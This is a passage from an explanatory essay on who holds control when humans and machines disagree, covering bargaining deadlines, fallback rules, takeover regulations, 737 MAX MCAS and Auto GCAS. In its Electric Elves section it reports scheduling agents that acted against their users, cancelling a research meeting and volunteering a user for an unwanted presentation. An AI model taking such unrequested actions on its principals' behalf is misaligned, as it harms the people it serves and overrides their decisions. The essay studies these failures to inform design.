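| Chance of no agreement by 12 s if both follow the formula | 19% | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| Chance of no agreement by 12 s if the person never yields | 43% | 2% | 11% |

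The chance of failure depends only on how high the cost has risen by 12 seconds. A higher cost makes failure less likely, but no finite cost can rule it out under a Rayleigh belief, because the distribution has no upper limit and some sides will have an extremely large stake.

The cost also has to affect the person as the machine assumes. In the formula, the cost is identical for both sides and both know it. When Rothfuß fitted cost curves of the form *a*·*t*^*b* to his participants' rounds, the exponent *b* averaged about 2, as in the first two curves here, but ranged from almost 0 to 14.5. Some people therefore behaved as if the pressure came almost entirely at the beginning, and others almost entirely at the end. A machine that assumed one curve for everybody would misjudge when many of them were about to give way. A designer can program a machine to count delay as a loss, but a passenger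 who enjoys the argument or is in no hurry may not feel any loss.

Rothfuß accepts that the war of attrition doesn't guarantee an agreement, and he expects it to produce a less yielding machine that may seem stubborn. He considers it unsuitable for highly time-sensitive situations. It better suits choices that can wait, such as where to stop for lunch on a long drive, when a few more minutes of disagreement are annoying but harmless. At the junction, the car needs a lane after 12 seconds regardless of the cost curve, so the designer would have to add a hard deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes.

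## How does a fixed deadline change who is in control?

Rothfuß argues that a hard deadline, such as the one at the junction, ends the equality between human and machine if they can't agree in time. A machine built on the negotiation model gives way, which leaves the human with the higher authority. If a machine built on the war of attrition is still holding out, Rothfuß gives it the higher authority. He adds that two humans or two machines that can't agree would also lose their equality.

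The second half of this argument leaves out a fallback rule, which determines what happens if the deadline arrives without agreement. If neither the machine nor the passenger has given in after 12 seconds, the car still has to go somewhere. The machine prevails only if the car then takes the machine's road, or if the passenger gives in beforehand because she expects a worse outcome otherwise. Rothfuß doesn't say which he has in mind. The conflict deal that negotiating programs fix in advance is one such rule, but he doesn't bring it into the argument about deadlines.

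### Reasoning back from the deadline

To analyse a deadline, game theorists first work out what each side would do at the last moment, given the fallback rule, and then use that answer to work out what each would do a moment earlier.

*Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) uses a simple game to show how much the last moment matters. A proposer offers to share a fixed sum with a responder. If the responder refuses, the proposer can either make a better offer or end the game. Suppose the sum is ten coins and both get nothing if the game ends without a deal. The responder can refuse an offer of five, because the proposer would rather offer six than get nothing, and can keep refusing until the offer reaches nine. In theory, the proposer keeps only the smallest possible share, but the results in the experiments were less extreme.

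If the proposer can't make another offer after a deadline, the last offer before it is final. A responder who cares only about coins should then accept even a single coin. Both sides can propose and refuse as before, but the deadline has moved eight of the ten coins from the responder to the proposer.

The same reasoning applies to the four options used earlier. Options A, B, C and D are worth 7, 5, 3 and 1 to the person and 1, 3, 5 and 7 to the machine. Suppose both sides know these values, neither loses anything by waiting, and either can make or accept an offer until the 12 seconds are up.

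If the person's choice stands when there is no agreement by the deadline, she can get A by waiting. She has no reason to accept anything else at any point before then, even if the machine never concedes. If the machine's choice stands, the machine can get D by waiting, provided its designer has not programmed it to concede.

If both sides get nothing unless they agree by the deadline, the result depends on who can still respond at the very end. Suppose the person needs half a second to react and the machine needs almost no time. During the last half-second, she can't respond to a new offer, but the machine can still accept one of hers. If she has offered only A, the machine has to choose between A, which is worth 1 to it, and nothing. A machine that maximizes value will accept A, and because she can predict this, she has no reason to offer anything else. The machine's quick reactions therefore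 put it at a disadvantage. But if the manufacturer has left out the code for accepting A, she has to choose between D, which is worth 1 to her, and nothing, so she should accept D before the last half-second begins.

The table shows the result for a patient person who knows what kind of machine she is dealing with.

| If there is no agreement | Machine that concedes in time | Machine that seeks the highest value | Machine that never concedes |
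|---|---|---|---|
| The person's choice stands | A | A | A |
| The machine's choice stands | A | D | D |
| Neither gets anything | A | A | D |

Rothfuß is right about the machine that concedes in time, since the person gets A under every rule. But a machine that never concedes gains nothing by holding out if the person's choice stands at the deadline. His claim about the war of attrition holds only under one of the other two rules, and only if the machine has enough at stake to hold out past the deadline, since a machine in a war of attrition does eventually concede.

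### Choosing a fallback

A designer can also pick a fallback that is neither side's first choice. Suppose the car takes option B if the person and the machine don't agree by the deadline. If their interests are directly opposed, any option the person prefers to B is worse than B for the machine, and vice versa. If both sides are also patient, one of them will always prefer to wait for B, so whoever sets the fallback has in effect already made the decision.

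A fallback outside the list leaves more room for bargaining. For example, the car could drive round the block and come back to the junction, which might be worth 2 to each side. The person would then refuse D and a value-seeking machine would refuse A, because each would get only 1 from the option it refused, leaving B and C. The machine's quick reactions would still put it at a disadvantage, so the person would probably get B, but the machine would get 3 instead of the 1 it got before. A mediocre fallback thus protects each side from its worst outcome, which a fallback worth nothing to either side would not do.

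None of these rules is complete if the passenger is reading and has not chosen a road. "The person's choice stands", for example, has no choice to apply to, so the designer needs a fallback. In a moving car, the fallback may be to stay in the current lane. If the planner picked that lane a kilometre earlier, staying in it favours the machine, even though nobody intended that.

### What people do when time is running out

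People often reach agreement close to a deadline. In one sample of court cases, 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial, and 13% settled on the day of the trial. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) found the same pattern in the laboratory, with agreements concentrated near the end of the allotted time. This concentration varied much less with the bargaining conditions than other features of the outcome did.

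When negotiators lose nothing by waiting, one explanation for why they delay agreement until the deadline is that each side hopes to make the last offer. *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* (Yildiz, 2004) offers another explanation, that both sides are optimistic about their bargaining power. If each expects to be in a strong position later, neither will accept what the other would concede now. In his model, the delay disappears if the deadline falls at a random time and the sides can make offers as often as they like.

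A designer could use a random cut-off for a choice such as where to stop for lunch, but at the junction the deadline depends on the road. A shrinking bar on the screen would show the passenger exactly how long she can hold out.

A car needs time to act on an agreement. If changing lanes takes four seconds, an agreement reached one second before the junction is useless, so the designer has to set the bargaining deadline earlier than the physical one. Making the fallback worse would not solve the problem of late agreement. Theory on bargaining with private information predicts that a worse fallback leads to more agreements, but also that a larger share of them come right at the deadline.

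Giving people less time to negotiate doesn't reliably make them concede sooner. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* compares pairs of people who had different amounts of time to divide a sum of money. Pairs that failed to agree got nothing. First proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar at every level of time pressure. But pairs with less time failed to agree more often, especially if their first proposals were far apart, and they were less likely to settle on an equal split. Among the pairs that agreed, last-moment agreements were more common under time pressure, but this difference disappeared when the analysis included the pairs that failed.

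It seems people with less time bargained much as they would have anyway, but more of them ran out of time. If passengers behave the same way, cutting the window from 12 seconds to 4 would leave more decisions to the fallback rule, and so give more control to whichever side that rule favours.

### Silence as consent or refusal

At step 6 of the ten-step scale, the passenger has until a deadline to veto the machine's decision, and the machine acts if she says nothing. Human-factors researchers call this management by exception. At step 5, the machine acts only if she approves, which they call management by consent.

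An example with invented figures shows what is at stake in the choice between them. The planner's suggestion is right at nine junctions in ten. The passenger answers in time at six junctions in ten, and when she answers, she is always right. The two arrangements then lead to different errors:

- By exception, the car takes the wrong road when the planner is wrong and she is silent, which happens at 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of junctions.
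- By consent, the car fails to act on a good suggestion when the planner is right and she is silent, which happens at 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of junctions.

Management by exception is better here as long as taking a wrong road is less than nine times as bad as missing a good one. The limit of nine depends on the planner's accuracy but not on how often she answers, because both errors happen only when she is silent. It holds only if the planner is as accurate when she is silent as when she answers. If she tends to be silent when the traffic is confusing, and the planner is also worse in confusing traffic, management by exception is less attractive than it appears from these figures.

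Management by consent also requires that the machine be able to hold off acting while it waits for approval. An email program can leave a message unsent, but a car keeps moving. If the car is already in the lane for going straight, withholding approval to go straight changes nothing unless the car has another safe place to go.

The power to refuse an action doesn't help a person who doesn't see what is wrong with it. In an experiment on management by consent, 30 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either an instruction had incompatible goals or the flight deck automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not block the automation's proposed action. They did worst with conflicts caused by how the automation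 carried out an instruction, and they were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

The researchers blamed poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Under these conditions, a pilot who approves a proposal keeps the formal right to decide, but the machine has effective control. Changing the fallback from consent to exception would matter less than it seems, because a pilot who sees no conflict would let the action go ahead either way.

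Some current designs switch between the two. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for air traffic controllers with three modes. In manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In the middle mode, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm it. In the strongest mode, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The assistant selects a mode based on current and predicted traffic, the controller's task load and the controller's estimated readiness. To estimate readiness, the designers consider signals such as brain activity and heart rate.

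If the assistant moves to its strongest mode during peaks in traffic, it will rely on the controller's veto when she is least likely to use it, because she may be too busy to read the notification. Veyrié and colleagues limit the possible damage by restricting the assistant to support tasks that are not safety-critical, so keeping aircraft apart remains the controller's job in every mode. Their paper describes the design and the views of expert controllers, but it does not measure whether controllers catch the assistant's mistakes in time.

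### How long should a machine wait for an answer?

A machine that asks a person for a decision can wait a fixed time for the answer and then decide for itself. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, found that this rule worked badly in the Electric Elves, software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California run its meetings. Each member's agent had to tell the other members whether its user would arrive on time. The user usually knew better than the agent but was not always there to ask.

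In the first version, an agent that asked its user for a decision waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other members sat in the meeting room. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user didn't answer in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

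Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that the agent follows until somebody decides. In the strategy *H*(5)*A*, the human has five minutes to decide, and if she doesn't, the agent decides. A step marked *D* changes the plan to allow more time, for example by postponing the meeting.

To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected value of each. For a strategy in which the agent waits until time *T* and then decides, the expected value is the sum of two parts:

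- For each moment before *T*, the chance that the user answers at that moment × (the value of her decision − the cost of waiting until then)
- The chance that she has not answered by *T* × (the value of the agent's decision − the cost of waiting until *T*)

In this example, the answering times are the paper's estimates, but the decision values and the waiting penalty are invented. A user takes five minutes on average to answer a message on her office computer and an hour on her handheld device. Her decision is worth 50, the agent's is worth 15, and the penalty for waiting *t* minutes is *t*²/2. Until she answers, her chance of answering in the next minute stays the same, however long the agent has already waited.

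| Strategy | User in her office | User on a handheld device |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides at once | 15 | 15 |
| The agent waits 5 minutes, then decides | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| The agent waits for the best length of time, then decides | 31.2 (7 minutes) | 15.2 (35 seconds) |
| The agent waits for ever | 25 | −3,550 |

The agent should stop waiting when the expected gain from another minute no longer exceeds the loss from delay. In the office, the chance of an answer is one in five per minute, and her decision is worth 35 more than the agent's, so another minute brings an expected gain of about 7. After *t* minutes, the loss from delay grows by *t* per minute, so the agent should decide after seven minutes. With the handheld device, the expected gain is only 35/60, or about 0.58, per minute, so the agent should decide after 0.58 minutes. The same comparison determines when a side should quit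 in the war of attrition.

A five-minute limit is therefore nearly ideal for one user and worse than not asking at all for the other. In this calculation, the user who is harder to reach also loses control sooner, even though her judgement is just as good. If the loss from waiting grew at a constant rate instead of accelerating, the comparison between waiting and deciding would give the same result at every moment, so the agent should either decide at once or wait until the user answers.

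*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* gives expected values for the Electric Elves. In that system, the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, which explains the enormous losses from waiting forever.

| Situation | Agent decides at once | Waits for ever | Waits, then decides | Waits, buys time, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
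| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking the user helps a lot before a small meeting, but it doesn't help before a large one if she is away, because so many people would be waiting for an answer that may not come. Giving her more time to answer helps slightly, and only in the first row. Extra time is generally most useful when she is moderately likely to answer. If she is very likely to answer, she will do so soon anyway, and if she is very unlikely to, the extra time is wasted.

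A car can also slow down before the junction, which gives the passenger a few more seconds to answer but delays the drivers behind.

Scerri and colleagues also varied how much harm it did to keep the team waiting, and counted how often the agent planned to ask its user. It planned to ask most often when the harm was moderate. When waiting did little harm, the agent's own decisions were good enough. The agent also decided for itself when waiting was very harmful, even though its decisions were poor, because the risk of getting no answer was too great. Time pressure can therefore shift control to the machine when the person's judgement would be most valuable.

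Ten people used the system heavily during the second half of 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. After the change to planned strategies, the agents did not repeat the serious mistakes described above. However, some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. They could overrule their agents but still adjusted their behaviour to the agents' default actions.

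### When the machine asks the driver to take over

The car needs a different fallback when the machine is the one that wants to give up control. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes for itself in its lane. It covers speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can override the system at any time. When the system reaches the limits of what it can handle, it has to ask the driver to take over, in a procedure called a transition demand:

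1. The system issues the demand and keeps driving. It also turns off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more insistent.
3. If the driver has still not taken over, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop. It may not start this until at least ten seconds after the demand began.
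4. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over.
5. Once the car has stopped, the system switches itself off, and the car does not move again until someone drives it manually.

The ten seconds are a minimum, and the manufacturer can give the driver longer. But after a severe failure of the car or the system, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

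If the need for a takeover is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the system has to issue the takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The demand therefore has to come at least about 520 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down first.

This fallback carries out neither side's choice. The system can't hand a moving car to a sleeping driver, and the driver can't keep the system driving by ignoring its demand. Owan's robot controller, by contrast, stays in charge if the operator doesn't answer.

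The system also has to check beforehand that the driver can respond. It counts her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If she unfastens her seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, it issues a transition demand. These checks show that a driver is awake and in place, but not that she knows what is happening on the road. Ten seconds is also much shorter than the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves before taking over.

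The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the version described here dates from January 2023. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The next amendments are due for a vote in March 2027, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), they concern approval procedures and manufacturers' safety management rather than the time drivers have to take over. A broader regulation covers systems that handle all of the driving. UN News (2026) reports that it requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human.

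Stopping is not always safe either. The regulation requires the car to stop in the place that minimises risk, such as the hard shoulder, but only if the system can change lanes during the manoeuvre. Otherwise the car stops in its own lane, on a motorway where traffic behind may be travelling at 130 km/h.

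## What happens with real machines that always give way, or keep insisting?

In theory, a passenger who knows that a route planner will give way before the deadline can get the route she wants by waiting, and a machine that never gives way can win even when it is wrong. Evidence on both points comes from experiments with money at stake, from self-driving taxis and from air accidents.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

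*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments on how people treat a machine they expect to cooperate. Each participant played one game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent that imitated people's choices in the same game.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

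In the game of chicken, both players decide at the same time whether to yield or push on. If both yield, each gets 70 points. If only one pushes on, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both push on, neither gets anything.

| Game | Decisions | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 201 | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 150 | 75% | 34% |
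| Prisoner's dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 100 | 43% | 22% |

The gap is widest among second players in the trust game, who knew that the other side had already cooperated. Mistrust doesn't explain the gap, because 83% of second players had expected the AI agent to cooperate and 79% had expected a person to.

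In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100. People cooperated with the AI agent about as often as with a person in that game, so a wish to beat machines doesn't explain the exploitation either. They seem to have exploited the machine when they stood to gain, and because they minded doing so less. In the reciprocity game, which Karpus and colleagues designed themselves, the other side takes a risk with nothing extra to gain, and the participant then decides whether to share the winnings. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty if the other side was a machine.

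Chicken is the closest of these games to a dispute over who goes first. If *q* is the chance that the other side yields, pushing on averages 100*q* points and yielding averages 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*). Pushing on is therefore better when *q* exceeds 0.4, and it earns 100 points instead of 70 against a machine that always yields.

The evidence from this game is weaker than that from the trust game. The difference between 69% and 56% is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, as is the difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Karpus and colleagues later repeated the trust game with 422 people and chicken with 214, using different descriptions of the AI agent. People still exploited it in the trust game, even when its winnings went to an institution. In chicken, more people cooperated than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater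 caution during the pandemic.

The habit also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) tested 600 people in Japan on the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma and compared them with the earlier American players. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with the AI agent and 66% with a person. Those who exploited the agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

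Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation as absent in Japan. That is a little too strong, because a gap of ten percentage points could be chance or a small real effect. The difference between the two countries is much clearer. If a planner always concedes, people might therefore yield to it more often in one country than in another, even with the same software.

All of these games were single encounters between strangers. Someone who rides in the same car every day has more chances to learn that it gives way, but she may also come to depend on its advice.

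### Pedestrians and self-driving cars

A pedestrian at a crossing without traffic lights often has the legal right to go first, but she usually checks whether the driver is slowing down. Although she has formal authority, a driver who doesn't slow down has effective control.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses the encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game of chicken. Each side would like to go first, and a collision is the worst result for both. *Programmed for safety, automated vehicles promise slow going* (The Register, 2016) explains that pedestrians hold back because they know a human driver might run them over. Self-driving cars are designed to avoid risk, so in Millard-Ball's model pedestrians can step out in front of them with impunity.

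Even a small chance that a car won't stop can be enough to make a pedestrian wait. Suppose, to use invented figures, that being hit is 100,000 times as bad for her as waiting ten seconds. She should then step out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below one in 100,000. She would wait if human drivers fail to stop once in a thousand times, but step out in front of self-driving cars if they fail once in a million times.

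Now suppose that one car in twenty has a human driver and the pedestrian can't tell which. The chance that the next car won't stop is then about one in 20,000, and she waits for every car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's similar point that people can exploit self-driving cars only if they can recognise them. The few human drivers protect the other cars, just as a few obstinate machines would give a whole fleet an advantage in bargaining.

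A manufacturer can hardly create that doubt on purpose. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* points out that a car that saw a pedestrian and still hit her would cause enormous legal problems, and that Volvo and Google had already promised to accept liability for collisions.

Millard-Ball expects mixed results from cars that always give way to pedestrians. In his 2016 blog post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he imagines Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. But he also thinks such cars could help turn city districts into places for people on foot, according to UC Santa Cruz, his university. Giving way slows passengers but benefits pedestrians, so a city might be happy with these cars even if their owners are not.

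#### Waymo's change of style

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since moved away from very cautious driving. Electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) reports that passengers and other road users complained because the cars used to wait for minutes behind badly parked vehicles and hesitate too long when merging. The cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake sooner.

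In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He says this is necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front.

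This supports Millard-Ball's prediction that very cautious cars will be slow in cities. It doesn't show that people were exploiting them, since the reported complaints were about cars that got stuck or hesitated. Waymo also hasn't built a car that refuses to yield, as the one in the pedestrian's story waited until he was out of its path.

The new style has drawbacks. In WUKY's radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the presenter mentioned abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child outside a primary school in Santa Monica. The Verge (2026) reports that the car braked from 17 to 6 mph before the impact and that the child had only minor injuries. It also reports that safety specialists were worried about such incidents, given Waymo's aim of more assertive driving. This one collision isn't enough evidence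 to tell whether that aim played a part.

Waymo calculates that, by the end of June 2026, its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million miles. This total combines the years before and after the cars' switch from cautious to assertive driving, so it can't show whether the assertive style is more or less safe.

### A machine that kept pushing the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changes how the aircraft pitches when its nose is high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moves the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail whose angle pushes the nose up or down. Pilots can also move the stabiliser, using a switch on the control wheel. For quick corrections they use the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind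 the stabiliser.

According to the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, the original MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. With a faulty sensor, the contest went as follows:

1. One sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees. A full movement took about nine seconds.
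2. A pilot could interrupt the movement and reverse it by pressing the trim switch.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset. Five seconds later, if the reading was still too high, it began a new movement, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved.

#### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. A mechanic had fitted the left sensor the day before, and nobody had noticed that an earlier repair had miscalibrated it.

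MCAS acted once when the crew first raised the flaps, and stopped when they lowered them again. After they raised the flaps a second time, it acted 26 times in six and a half minutes. For more than five minutes, the captain was able to counteract it. The flight recorder entries add up to about two minutes of nose-up trim by the crew and a little over a minute and a half of nose-down trim by MCAS. The stabiliser setting stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, where a lower number means a stronger push nose-down.

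He then asked the first officer to take over and talked to the air traffic controller. The first officer pressed the switch for shorter periods. The setting was 5.4 units when the next round began.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Nose-up trim by the first officer | Setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 |
| 39 | 3 s | 5 s | 3.4 |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 |
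| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | about 0.3 |
| 1 | Until the end | – | – |

By then he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force (about 42 kg), but the elevator could no longer counteract the stabiliser. The aircraft hit the sea and everyone on board died.

In the war of attrition, even a stubborn player has a time at which it quits. MCAS had no such time as long as the reading stayed high. The pilots' resistance also prolonged the contest, because MCAS could move the trim again each time they released the switch. After a one-second press, it paused for five seconds and then trimmed the nose down for up to nine seconds. Long presses could offset this trim, but only while a pilot kept making them.

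The crew of flight 610 could have stopped MCAS with two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault, used these switches and reached Jakarta safely. The flight 610 crew were looking for the cause in the checklist for unreliable airspeed, while the column shook to warn of a stall, the two pilots' instruments disagreed and the controller kept calling with new headings. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS.

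Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. Indonesian investigators concluded that this was wrong once MCAS acted repeatedly, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

The FAA at first concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the fault and deal with it. One crew's success was weak evidence for that, especially as another crew had just failed. In November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised procedure. Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS had acted four times on a false reading. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how opposing MCAS became harder and finally impossible. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the crash.

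#### The redesign

Boeing kept MCAS, because the aircraft needs it or something similar to meet the rules on handling, but changed the terms of the contest.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | It used one. | It uses both, and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. |
| Repetition | It could start again five seconds after each input by the pilot. | It acts once each time the angle becomes too high. |
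| After the pilot's input | It began a whole new movement. | It completes only what is left of the first one. |
| Limit | Repeated movements could add up without regard to the elevator. | It stops while the elevator can still control the nose. |
| Warning that the sensors disagree | It worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. | It is standard. |

The 21-degree difference on flight 610 would have kept the new version switched off. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Boeing therefore added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and stops false commands to the stabiliser. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the earlier order, which had relied on the pilots to deal with the fault.

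### An autopilot that was following instructions

The pilots of China Airlines flight 140 also failed to overcome the automatic movement of the stabiliser, this time in the opposite direction. On 26 April 1994, their Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan, with the co-pilot flying by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) found that he had accidentally moved the go-around lever, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb.

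An Airbus gained engine power and rose above its approach path. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the co-pilot pushed the column forward to get back down, and the crew then switched on the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode. The autopilot moved the stabiliser towards its nose-up limit to compensate for his push. The aircraft crashed, and only seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to the NTSB (1994), the American accident investigator.

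The pilot and the autopilot were cancelling each other's efforts, as in the steering game. In that game the car stays in the middle of the road, but in an aircraft the balance is more dangerous, because when the pilot eases his push, the stabiliser stays where the autopilot has put it.

The autopilot was following the mode the lever had selected, and its controller treated the co-pilot's push as a disturbance to correct. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines* explains that the crew could have stopped the conflict by disengaging the mode, but tried to overpower the autopilot instead. The investigators blamed both the airline and the manufacturer. A summary published by the University of Bielefeld lists inadequate training on the autopilot, the lever's position beneath the throttle and unclear writing in the manual.

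### A machine that takes over at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted under high acceleration, lost their sense of direction or concentrated too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

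The designers of the ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) ranked three requirements: first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and last to prevent collisions. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system does nothing unless it can establish both that there is a danger and that acting would make things safer.

The system works in the background:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain.
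2. It adds a safety margin to the height of the ground, to allow for errors in the map and delays in the system. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Details* gives this margin as only a couple of hundred feet.
3. If the predicted path falls below that height, it checks itself for errors before it acts.
4. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

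The small margin keeps Auto GCAS from interfering with low flying. According to Aviation Today (2018), the system acts only once the aircraft has passed the point at which a pilot could still react. The reasoning is that a pilot who was conscious and knew where he was would have pulled up by then. The pilot can still override it. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that on the F-35, the system first prompts the pilot and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond.

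Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a student who fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to pull his F-16 up, and he came round in time to help. Other counts are slightly lower, probably because they are older. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. FAA VAIL Project reports that in more than eight years no F-16 with the system had crashed in this way.

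These figures come mostly from organisations that developed the system, but the result is hard to dispute because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have died. The counts don't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this problem and proposes a controller that adapts its limits to the aircraft's current flight conditions.

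### Why one kind of insistence works

The most obvious difference between MCAS and Auto GCAS is sensor reliability. MCAS acted on one false reading, whereas Auto GCAS checks itself and does nothing if it finds a possible fault. But reliable sensors are not enough. Investigators traced the Nagoya crash to a lever, a mode and the crew's training, and the autopilot would still have tried to climb even with perfect data.

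Timing affects how much a machine can infer from what the pilot does. Auto GCAS waits until a pilot's failure to act is a sign that he can't. MCAS and the Airbus autopilot opposed pilots who were plainly awake and pushing or pulling the other way. Those inputs were good evidence that the pilots disagreed with the system, but they didn't make either system stop.

The pilots in both accidents could feel something moving the nose but did not know why. Mercier's robot operators had the same difficulty when they missed the battery icon. A pilot who wakes up in a steep pull close to the ground hardly needs an explanation. A display that named the system moving the stabiliser might have sent the Lion Air crew to the right checklist, although crews under stress miss displays too.

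The two Lion Air flights come closest to a controlled comparison. Both had the same aircraft, sensor fault and software, and neither crew's manual mentioned MCAS. The main difference was that one crew used the cutout switches. An easy way to shut off the automation can therefore make up for other failings, but only if the crew finds it. In both the MCAS and Nagoya accidents, the pilots naturally kept opposing the movement, which made MCAS activate again and led to more nose-up trim at Nagoya. A safer design would give way when the pilot keeps resisting, or at least stop increasing its own effort.

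Auto GCAS also has an easier problem than most machines that insist. Pilots don't want to hit the ground, so it seldom has to act against their wishes. But a passenger may prefer a slower road to the one a route planner picks.

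## Who has the final say when the machine is a software agent?

A software agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that organises a person's week. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting. The assistant has to ask sometimes, or it will do things the person would have refused, but it is no use if it asks about everything.

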